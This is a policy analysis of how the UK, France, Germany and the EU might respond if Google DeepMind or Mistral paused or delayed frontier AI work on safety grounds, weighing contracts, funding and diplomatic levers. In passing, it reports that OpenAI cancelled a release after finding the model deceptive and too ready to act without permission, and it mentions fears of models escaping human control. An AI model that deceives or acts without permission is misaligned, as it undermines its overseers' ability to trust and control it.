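The government and the lab set out much of their cooperation in an agreement of 11 December 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is meant to carry out Britain's AI growth plan and prepare the country for "transformative AI". It lasts 36 months, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025), so it should run until December 2028. Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, signed it.

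In public services, the main product is Gemini for Government, which is meant to cut bureaucracy and automate routine tasks. ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research* also describes a version of Gemini for teachers, based on the national curriculum. In a pilot in Northern Ireland, teachers saved an average of 10 hours a week. Schools and departments could keep using existing versions during a pause in training, and would lose access only if Google withdrew a released model.

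British scientists are to get priority access to Google DeepMind's research tools. Claridge (2025) reported in *UK Government partners with Google on AI deal* that the company would also open its first automated research laboratory in Britain in 2026, run by human researchers with help from AI tools. Some of this work might continue if Google DeepMind stopped building frontier models, since a tool for one branch of science doesn't always need the most capable general-purpose model. The work would be disrupted more if Alphabet also moved the scientists or their computing power elsewhere.

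*Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced on the same day that AISI has its own agreement with the lab on safety and security research. The lab agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas and to publish joint reports. If the lab delayed a release, AISI could still study the finished model. If the lab left frontier work, AISI would lose a partner in Britain and depend more on developers in America, where it has already had trouble getting access.

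The effect on jobs is uncertain. A lab that pauses training still needs its researchers and could move many of them to safety work. But Google DeepMind has been losing senior people to competitors, including Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. A long halt could encourage others to leave, although Britain would keep their skills if they joined a competitor's London office.

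Ministers also worry about investment. In its press release on the December agreement, the UK government said a technology pact with the United States had helped secure more than £24 billion in private investment commitments in November 2025 alone. That sum covers the whole technology industry, so a halt at one lab would put only part of such investment at risk. A halt could still embarrass a government that presents Britain as a good place to build AI.

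### If the lab delayed a release

The British government's record suggests it would most likely endorse a halt by Google DeepMind. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told developers in October not to release a system whose risks they could not control, and since 2024 the government has supported the promises developers made at the Seoul summit. Ministers would find it awkward to criticise a lab for following their advice.

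Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but limited access to it. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing such advanced capabilities safely required a gradual approach, according to *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a Slovenian report. Google offered the American government access first and planned to collect testers' feedback before a wider release. This falls short of a halt, because Google presented it as a gradual release and not a postponement. Twelve days after the announcement, Narayan said that AISI was testing Argon, and in his reported remarks he didn't ask Google to hurry.

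The government would therefore most likely support the halt publicly and offer to test the model. This inference is fairly strong if the danger is a weapon or a cyberattack, but weaker if the lab is worried about bias, which AISI no longer focuses on.

The government might also want the model for itself. In June Narayan treated access to frontier models as a defence issue, so he could praise Google for withholding a model from the public and also ask for a copy for Britain's cyber defenders. Google might agree if it mainly feared misuse by criminals, but if it feared losing control of the model, giving copies to more users would defeat the purpose of the halt.

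Ministers could also say nothing. Zvi reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman described the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the normal course of business, although the company had found the model deceptive and too ready to act without permission. If Google explained a delay in similar terms, the government could tolerate it without taking a public position on the danger.

### If the lab paused training

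Burnham has come close to endorsing the reason for such a pause, but not the pause itself. His main principle is that people must always keep control of AI, and AISI told him in November that nobody knows how to guarantee this. When he spoke to Hassabis, he asked about the lab's research, how concerned Hassabis was about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. Downing Street didn't report that he asked the lab to slow down.

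Judging by the record, the British government would probably tolerate a pause of a few weeks with a stated end, and might endorse it. Ministers have a precedent in Anthropic's training delay, which was to last until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If Google DeepMind did the same, Burnham could present it as proof that responsible companies accept his principle. He would be taking a bigger economic risk than he did with Anthropic, because Google DeepMind is in London.

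An indefinite pause would test him more. Ministers have justified spending on safety partly because it helps AI spread through the economy, and a lab that stopped improving its models would do little for that aim. They would probably ask the lab privately what it would take to resume, and these questions would turn into pressure as the pause went on. No minister has said this, so it is a weaker inference than the one about a delayed release.

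The government's response would depend heavily on AISI's view. The lab might have no finished model to show, but its agreement with AISI covers data and ideas as well as models, so AISI could examine unfinished versions and the evidence that had worried the researchers. If AISI agreed that the danger was real, ministers would find it hard to press the lab to resume, particularly after Burnham published its warning. If AISI found the evidence weak, the lab would lose its best ally in government.

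### If the lab left frontier work

The record is more limited in this case, but it suggests that the British government would press Google DeepMind to resume work and would fund a replacement. Starmer's government lobbied Washington when Britain lost access to an American model it had been able to use for only three days. It would probably do more to keep a lab that has been in London since 2010. The comparison is imperfect because in June the developer also wanted the model back.

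If Google DeepMind halted, a government department could move from Gemini to another company's model, since Britain already has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. The lab itself would be harder to replace, and Britain would no longer have a leading frontier lab of its own.

A British successor would be far more expensive. Mathur put Alphabet's expected spending on AI infrastructure and related projects at about $205 billion for 2026, while Britain's sovereign AI fund has £500 million in total. The government could more realistically hire some of the lab's researchers for AISI or help them start smaller companies, which would preserve their expertise but not a frontier developer.

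### The levers London has

| Lever | What the government could do | Could it make the lab resume? |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Offer Google more public work, or choose other suppliers | Unlikely. British public contracts are probably a small part of Alphabet's business |
| Funding | Offer grants or investment | No. Alphabet doesn't need the money |
| Computing power | Offer time on public supercomputers | No. Google has its own data centres and designs its own chips |
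| Investment screening | Examine or block purchases of AI companies | No. A halt isn't a purchase |
| Persuasion | Appeal to executives, or offer AISI's help with the safety problem | Possibly, if the lab is unsure of the danger or can fix it |
| A new law | Change the rules for developers in Britain | Very unlikely. A law can forbid research more easily than it can compel it |

The December agreement adds little to these. According to the UK government, it is voluntary, isn't legally binding, contains no financial commitments and doesn't affect future procurement decisions, so Google could halt without breaking it. The government could also buy from someone else, but that would punish Google for caution and force the services that use Gemini to change systems.

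The investment screening power comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, so it was not available when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. If Alphabet responded to a halt by selling the lab or its technology, ministers could use the power to try to block an unsuitable buyer, but they couldn't make Alphabet train a model.

Even a law ordering a lab to continue would be hard to enforce. Parliament could fine the company, but it couldn't make researchers do good work on a model they believed was dangerous, and Alphabet could move the project to California. Such a law would also contradict what Burnham has said about human control.

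Technical help is the government's most promising way to shorten a halt. If the lab had stopped because its safeguards were weak, AISI could test improved versions and tell the company when they seemed good enough, which might end the halt sooner without asking anyone to ignore the danger. This would help little if Alphabet had stopped for commercial reasons and presented the decision as a safety measure, although AISI might detect the pretence.

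### A diplomatic opportunity or a lost asset

A halt could help Burnham in the G20, where he wants agreement on keeping AI under human control. Britain has mostly asked other countries' companies to be careful. If a lab in London made a real sacrifice for safety, he could ask American and Chinese developers to do the same, and he could offer AISI's findings as evidence. He would be most persuasive if the lab let outsiders confirm both the danger and the halt.

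Some former opponents would support him. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who created AISI, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that "when the labs themselves are asking for speed limits, governments should listen". Sunak advises Anthropic, so he isn't neutral. He also said governments had to be honest about the trade-off between slowing down and keeping an advantage over China.

That trade-off underlies the opposing view that the lab is a national asset and its halt would help competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain first, which would weaken Britain's position in the industry but leave the American lead over China largely intact. Chinese developers would benefit more if the halt lasted long enough for them to catch up with Google, or if Britain persuaded other Western labs to stop too. The US government might object more strongly than Britain, since it regards American companies'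 models as its own concern.

The diplomatic argument would probably outweigh the fear of losing an asset if the halt were short and AISI could confirm the danger, because Britain would lose little and Burnham has already tied his reputation to human control. If DeepMind left frontier work, the fear of losing an asset would probably matter more. The government's response to anything between these cases would depend heavily on the state of the economy and on whether other developers slowed down too.

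Several kinds of evidence would show which view had prevailed:

- **The first request.** A government mainly concerned with safety would ask for the test results and send in AISI. One mainly concerned with competition would ask when work would restart.
- **Money.** New funds for AISI to study the problem would suggest support for the halt, while subsidies for a competitor's frontier model would suggest that ministers wanted to get around it.
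- **Requests to other labs.** If Burnham asked OpenAI and Anthropic to match the halt, he would be treating it as an example to follow. If he invited them to expand in London and take over the work, he would be treating it as a loss.
- **Private messages.** Letters to Pichai or papers from Burnham's cabinet committee on AI could reveal pressure that ministers denied in public, but they might not come out for years.

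Anthropic may provide an earlier test. If the company extends its delay, Burnham will have to decide whether to publicly support a longer pause. His decision would only partly indicate how he would respond to a halt by Google DeepMind, because Britain has much less to lose from a halt in San Francisco than from one in London.

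## How France, Germany and the EU would receive a halt by Mistral

Unlike Google DeepMind, Mistral has no foreign owner to consult before a halt. France, Germany and the European Commission would probably accept a short delay to the release of a dangerous model. They would be less patient with a long pause in training, because all three want European alternatives to American and Chinese AI, and Mistral is the main one. None of them has said how it would respond, so these are inferences from how they have treated Mistral and what they said in 2026 about AI.

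### Mistral's money, customers and political access

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls the round the largest equity round in the history of European technology companies. A year earlier, Mistral was valued at €11.7 billion, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*. It is still small by American standards, with Anthropic valued at nearly 40 times as much, according to CNA's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

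Samsung led the round, but some of the money came from public investors. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank and already a shareholder, invested again, and Luxembourg invested for the first time. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the private firm EQT manages, was a co-lead. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, called it the European Commission's fund, though its backers also include companies such as Novo Holdings and Santander. Mistral's announcement doesn't give each investor's share, so it is unclear how much of the €3 billion was public.

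These stakes give the French state and the Commission mixed interests. The French state would lose money if a halt reduced Mistral's value, and the Commission backs a fund that owns part of a company the Commission's own AI Office regulates. All the investors in the September round together bought only about a seventh of Mistral, so the fund's stake is too small to let the Commission order the company to train a model. But the French state and the fund would both have a financial reason to ask when training would restart.

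Mistral has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which led the 2025 funding round and uses Mistral's technology in its production. SAP, Germany's largest software company, agreed to work with Mistral at a Franco-German summit in November 2025. Henrich reported in *Merz* that the Munich defence company Helsing would also use more French AI, but didn't name the supplier. A halt could worry manufacturers in at least three countries, and perhaps defence officials.

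The company has told these customers to expect rapid progress. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. In September its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said he expected the computing power Mistral owns to about double in five years, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*. Both figures can be right if Mistral rents most of the new capacity at first. A pause in training would leave some of it idle, although Mistral also rents out computing power and Microsoft has agreed to spend billions of dollars on its European infrastructure.

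Mensch also told reporters that customers want to be sure of getting better models in a year. He said Mistral could guarantee this only by continuing to train its own. A long training pause would break that promise even if every existing product kept working.

Mensch also has access to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. He and the heads of ASML, Airbus and Ericsson met her to ask for fewer rules and easier mergers, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*. Mensch was also one of seven chief executives who signed an article calling for more lenient AI regulation, The Stack reported. When he circulated it, he wrote that what Mistral and others did in the coming months would affect Europe's "prosperity and autonomy for the decades to come". If he announced a halt, officials who wanted him to resume could quote this back to him.

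### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

France and Germany had tried to shield local developers from regulation before. During negotiations over the EU's AI Act in late 2023, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models, then the term for large models that others build products on. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have published a description of each model's abilities and limits, and would at first have faced no penalties for breaking the code.

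The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. They also had companies to protect. France had Mistral, then a few months old, and Germany had another developer, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, also criticized strict rules.

The December 2023 agreement gave France and Germany part of what they wanted. It exempted many open-source models from some of the paperwork, but kept binding duties for general-purpose models and added more for the most capable ones. Days later, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced.

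This dispute is good evidence that the French and German governments resist rules that might slow a local developer. It is weaker evidence of how they would receive a halt that the developer imposed on itself. Mistral could cite the 2023 paper in its defence, because governments that wanted to trust companies to regulate themselves would look inconsistent if they objected the first time a company did so. German ministers could ignore that inconsistency more easily than Macron could, because Germany has had a new government since 2025.

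Mistral has since accepted written safety limits in the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice. The Seoul promise would probably not cover a model that trails the leaders, but the Code's stopping rule would apply if the model fell in the AI Act's systemic-risk tier. Mensch could therefore present a halt as compliance with European rules, which would be easier to defend in Brussels than a personal change of mind.

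### Whether Europe needs its own frontier models

If Mistral stopped, a government that thinks Europe must build its own models would lose a great deal, while one that thinks Europe can prosper by using other people's would lose little. European leaders disagreed throughout the autumn of 2026 about whether Europe needs its own models.

In October, Mensch argued in Le Monde that Europe should build its own AI models. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* quotes him rejecting the comparison between AI and the internet, which ran on open protocols that nobody owned. The owner of a closed AI model can raise the price, retire a version or cut off access, as Europeans had found in June when they lost two Anthropic models. In an essay that month, he put Europe's spending on American cloud and software at more than €260 billion a year. He later warned that Europe would get "leftovers"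 if it stopped building frontier models. Jarek Kutylowski, head of the German translation company DeepL, agreed that Europe needed its own models, because otherwise much of the profit from AI would go abroad.

In Berlin in November, Mensch called it a "complete trap" to focus on industrial AI and leave the underlying models to the United States and China, according to DCNews. Manufacturing is Mistral's largest market, so he wasn't dismissing industrial AI. He thought Europe had enough talent but lacked the capital and computing power to train advanced models.

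The opposing view has support in politics, business and research. Von der Leyen had said in September that Europe didn't need to develop the frontier technology itself to benefit most from it. Björn Ommer, an AI researcher at the University of Munich, told journalists that pursuing the largest language models would not make Europe sovereign. He preferred to invest in industrial and physical AI, where there is less competition and costs are lower, taz's *Wo Deutschland mit KI punkten könnte* reported. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American companies, estimated that sovereign AI would cost €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the EU's upper estimate.

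Ecosia, a Berlin search engine, dropped OpenAI for Mistral in May 2026, but its founder, Christian Kroll, announced in early October that it was leaving Mistral too. He complained that Mistral's models were a year behind the competition and that its servers were often overloaded. He also objected to its foreign investors and to the nuclear power in France's electricity supply. Ecosia moved to Melious, a service that runs open models from several developers, including the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Kroll said the switch halved his costs and improved quality, according to Punto Informatico's *Ecosia abbandona Mistral, delusa dalla qualità dei modelli AI*.

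Guillaume Lample, a Mistral co-founder, responded by offering Ecosia early access to a new model, Mistral Large 4. Kroll later softened his criticism and said he had chosen open models, not Chinese ones as such. Ecosia had left Mistral only about five months after announcing that it had chosen the company. One search engine's decision is weak evidence about the whole market, but it suggests how customers might behave in a long halt.

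Kroll concluded more broadly that Europe could use other countries' open models without spending billions on training its own (IT之家's *不满 Mistral 表现，德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型*). In the short term he is largely right, because nobody abroad can switch off a model that a European company has downloaded and runs on its own servers. Mensch replied that Chinese developers' schedules were unclear and that China might restrict exports, which are risks to later versions. If China did so while Mistral was halted, Europeans would have to make do with ageing models.

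### Germany's plan and the Dublin meeting

On 2 November 2026 the German government presented a plan to make Germany a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030. A task force under the digital ministry had worked on it since June and proposed 18 measures. The government wants to help establish at least three leading European AI laboratories by then, and Mistral would be an obvious candidate. EuroZprávy.cz's *Německo představilo ambiciózní plán* reported that the plan names Mistral as a possible partner. The state would also act as an "anchor customer", a large early buyer that helps European suppliers enter the market. But the measures do not commit the government to any spending.

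The task force wrote that the next 12 to 18 months would be decisive and that the chance to catch up would soon be gone, according to wallstreet-online's *Deutschland unter KI-Druck*. A six-month halt at Mistral would take up a third to a half of that time. At the summit where the government presented the plan, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that fear of AI's risks should not hinder its development, though he wanted human values and security interests to guide it (Albeu's *Merz calls for faster AI development and technological independence for Europe*). He also said he wanted European frontier models.

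Under its AI plan, however, Germany would secure access to the world's leading models while strengthening European alternatives, and would cooperate with Canada as well as France (FinanzNachrichten's *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor*). It could therefore turn to foreign suppliers during a halt, but this would mean accepting the dependence it is trying to reduce.

Eleven days later the leaders of the EU's 27 countries met in Dublin for their first strategic discussion of AI. Mensch joined the session on competitiveness. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks and has warned of AI's dangers, joined the session on AI's effects on society. The leaders took no major decisions and will return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

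Most of the plans leaders described afterwards were about growth. Macron wrote that there was "no time to lose" and that Europe should give its technology companies their first big contracts (Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026)). Von der Leyen said Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment for technological sovereignty, a total that included advanced AI models as well as chips and computing capacity (Report's *Costa* (2026)). In September she had said Europe need not lead in developing such models, but by November she was asking for money to build them.

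The leaders did discuss safety. Von der Leyen said before the meeting that they would consider the possibility of AI escaping human control. Estonia and Finland asked for a joint EU system for responding to serious AI incidents. Such a system could help a company that had found a dangerous fault, because the company would know whom to call and governments would have agreed in advance what to do. But it might not cover a developer that halted before an incident occurred.

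### What a six-month gap means for a halt

Xataka's *Un motor de búsqueda alemán ha rechazado a Mistral* reported that some analysts put Mistral Large 4 about six months behind the most capable models. If they are right, and Mistral stopped training for six months while everyone else continued at the same pace, it would be about 12 months behind when it resumed. The halt would hardly slow the frontier, because another company was going to build the world's best model anyway, but it would double the distance between that model and Europe's best.

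The six-month figure is rough, since different tests would give different gaps. Kroll estimated a gap of a year as Large 4 was coming out, in which case Mistral would be 18 months behind after the same halt. On either estimate, the halt would have almost no effect on the frontier, and Europe would fall further behind it by the full length of the halt.

For governments, Mistral is partly a backup in case they lose access to foreign models. Its customers can run its open-weight models on their own computers, so hospitals and factories could keep using the versions they had if Mistral paused training. But those versions would become a poorer substitute each month as foreign models improved.

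The gap would also affect how officials judged a warning. If Mistral reported that its next model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, a minister might answer that American models could probably do this already. The minister would be overlooking how Mistral releases its models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies, whereas the developer of a closed model can add a filter later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Mistral could therefore have a good reason to withhold a model that was weaker than American ones already on sale. Officials would do better to compare it with the most capable Chinese open models, because withholding it would reduce the risk much less if one of those had the same dangerous ability.

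### If Mistral delayed a release

Brussels would probably endorse a delay. This inference is fairly strong because Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen has already said that companies should not market systems they consider very dangerous, and the Code requires the same restraint. The AI Office would want to see the evidence but would have little reason to object.

The French and German governments would probably tolerate the delay without praising it. Neither has endorsed this kind of restraint as clearly as Britain's AI minister. But a delay of a few weeks would do them little harm, because customers could keep using Large 4. Germany's digital ministry called a stop to AI development unrealistic in September, but it wasn't talking about delaying a single model.

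Officials would probably suggest, as a compromise, that Mistral keep the weights private and offer the model as a monitored online service to companies such as Airbus. That would deal with the risk of criminals removing the safeguards. It would not help if Mistral feared losing control of the model, and it would disappoint customers who chose Mistral because they could run its models themselves.

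### If Mistral paused training

Judging by the record, Paris and Berlin would probably press Mistral to resume, at first in private. Macron thinks Europe has no time to lose, and a pause would use up some of the time before the German task force's deadline. Both governments might accept a short pause with a date for resuming. Germany might lose patience with an open-ended pause before France did, because Merz has already said that fear should not hold AI back, but France has more to lose as both host and shareholder. Which government would act first is a guess.

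Brussels would be more divided. In September, von der Leyen supported a slower pace for self-improving models, so she would find it awkward to condemn a European company for slowing down. But she also wants large sums for European models, which governments would be less willing to provide if the leading recipient had stopped. The AI Office would ask for technical documents. The Commission would most likely tolerate the pause publicly and press for a plan to end it.

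These governments would have more influence over Mistral than the British government would have over Google DeepMind. Alphabet doesn't need British money, but Mistral plans to raise more capital and wants large public contracts. Governments could make their investment or contracts conditional on a restart. They could also use the same money to support caution, for example by paying for safety research during the pause or by signing contracts that didn't require a new model every year. No government has proposed this, but it would cost less than losing the company.

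### If Mistral left frontier work

In this case all three would probably look for a replacement. The German government's innovation agency, SPRIND, already runs a contest to create new AI laboratories. The table shows the main sources of help that governments had announced by early December 2026.

| Source | Sum | Limits as a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| SPRIND's contest for new European AI labs | €125 million | A team that won every stage could receive at most €26.5 million |
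| Seven planned EU computing centres (AI gigafactories) | About €30 billion, public and private | Budget disputes are holding them up, and they supply computing power, not a developer |
| Germany as anchor customer | No binding sum | Helps only companies that already have something to sell |
| Von der Leyen's sovereignty target | At least €500 billion | Most of the money isn't secured, and much of it would go to chips and data centres |

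caleaeuropeana.ro's *Germania lansează o competiție de 125 milioane de euro* sets out the contest's three stages, from which the maximum for one team follows. It is less than 1% of what Mistral raised in September alone. Jano Costard, who runs the contest, called the €125 million only a first step towards billions in private investment. He also thought Europe couldn't compete with Anthropic by copying it and had to find new methods, which could take years and might fail. The information on the gigafactories and the missing money comes from reports that Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026) relayed after the Dublin meeting.

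AI models and computing power are scarce as well as money. An expert commission that advises the German government counted nine notable AI models from Germany between 2023 and 2025, against 250 from the United States. The publicly recorded computing power of large German data centres equalled about 26,000 advanced chips in 2025, against 1.4 million in the United States. Public bodies operate most of the German capacity, and EU state aid rules let private companies use it only for research that is not yet close to a product, according to The Decoder's *Germany and Europe's AI sector has strong research but few models* (2026). A company hoping to succeed Mistral would need its own computers or a change in those rules.

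Mistral's open models are available to download, so a successor could start from the last one, where its licence allowed. A replacement for Google DeepMind would lack that advantage. The successor might also hire some of the people who built Mistral's models. But the danger that led Mistral to stop frontier work would remain, and a government that funded the successor would have to explain why the new team could manage it.

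Governments could also give up on a European frontier lab and use foreign models, as those who want Europe to focus on applications recommend. After the June suspension and the German plan, this seems less likely in Germany than it did a year earlier. In France, it would mean abandoning Mistral, which Macron has promoted since at least the 2025 summit. The EU might find it easiest, since von der Leyen has already argued for it.

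### Whether officials would believe Mistral

A documented danger might be more persuasive coming from Mistral than from an American company. Lescure's objection in September, that the leading companies wanted to protect their position, would not apply to a company giving up its own. A warning from Mensch would also contradict what he had spent months telling European leaders. Officials in Paris could question his researchers in person.

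German businesses might not dismiss the warning either. In July Bitkom (2026), the country's main digital industry association, urged the government to make preparing for artificial general intelligence a national priority. It thought AI could plausibly match people in nearly all mental tasks between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

But officials might suspect Mistral of hiding a technical failure, and Kroll's complaints about quality would make that suspicion reasonable. Mistral could address it by letting outside testers reproduce the dangerous result. Without such a test, French ministers who wanted to protect the company might accept its explanation too readily, while officials elsewhere in Europe might be too sceptical.

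Officials who accepted the evidence might still press Mistral to restart once it had fixed the fault. But if a model six months behind the leaders was dangerous enough to stop, the models ahead of it might be dangerous too, and European governments could raise that with Washington without relying on an American company's word.
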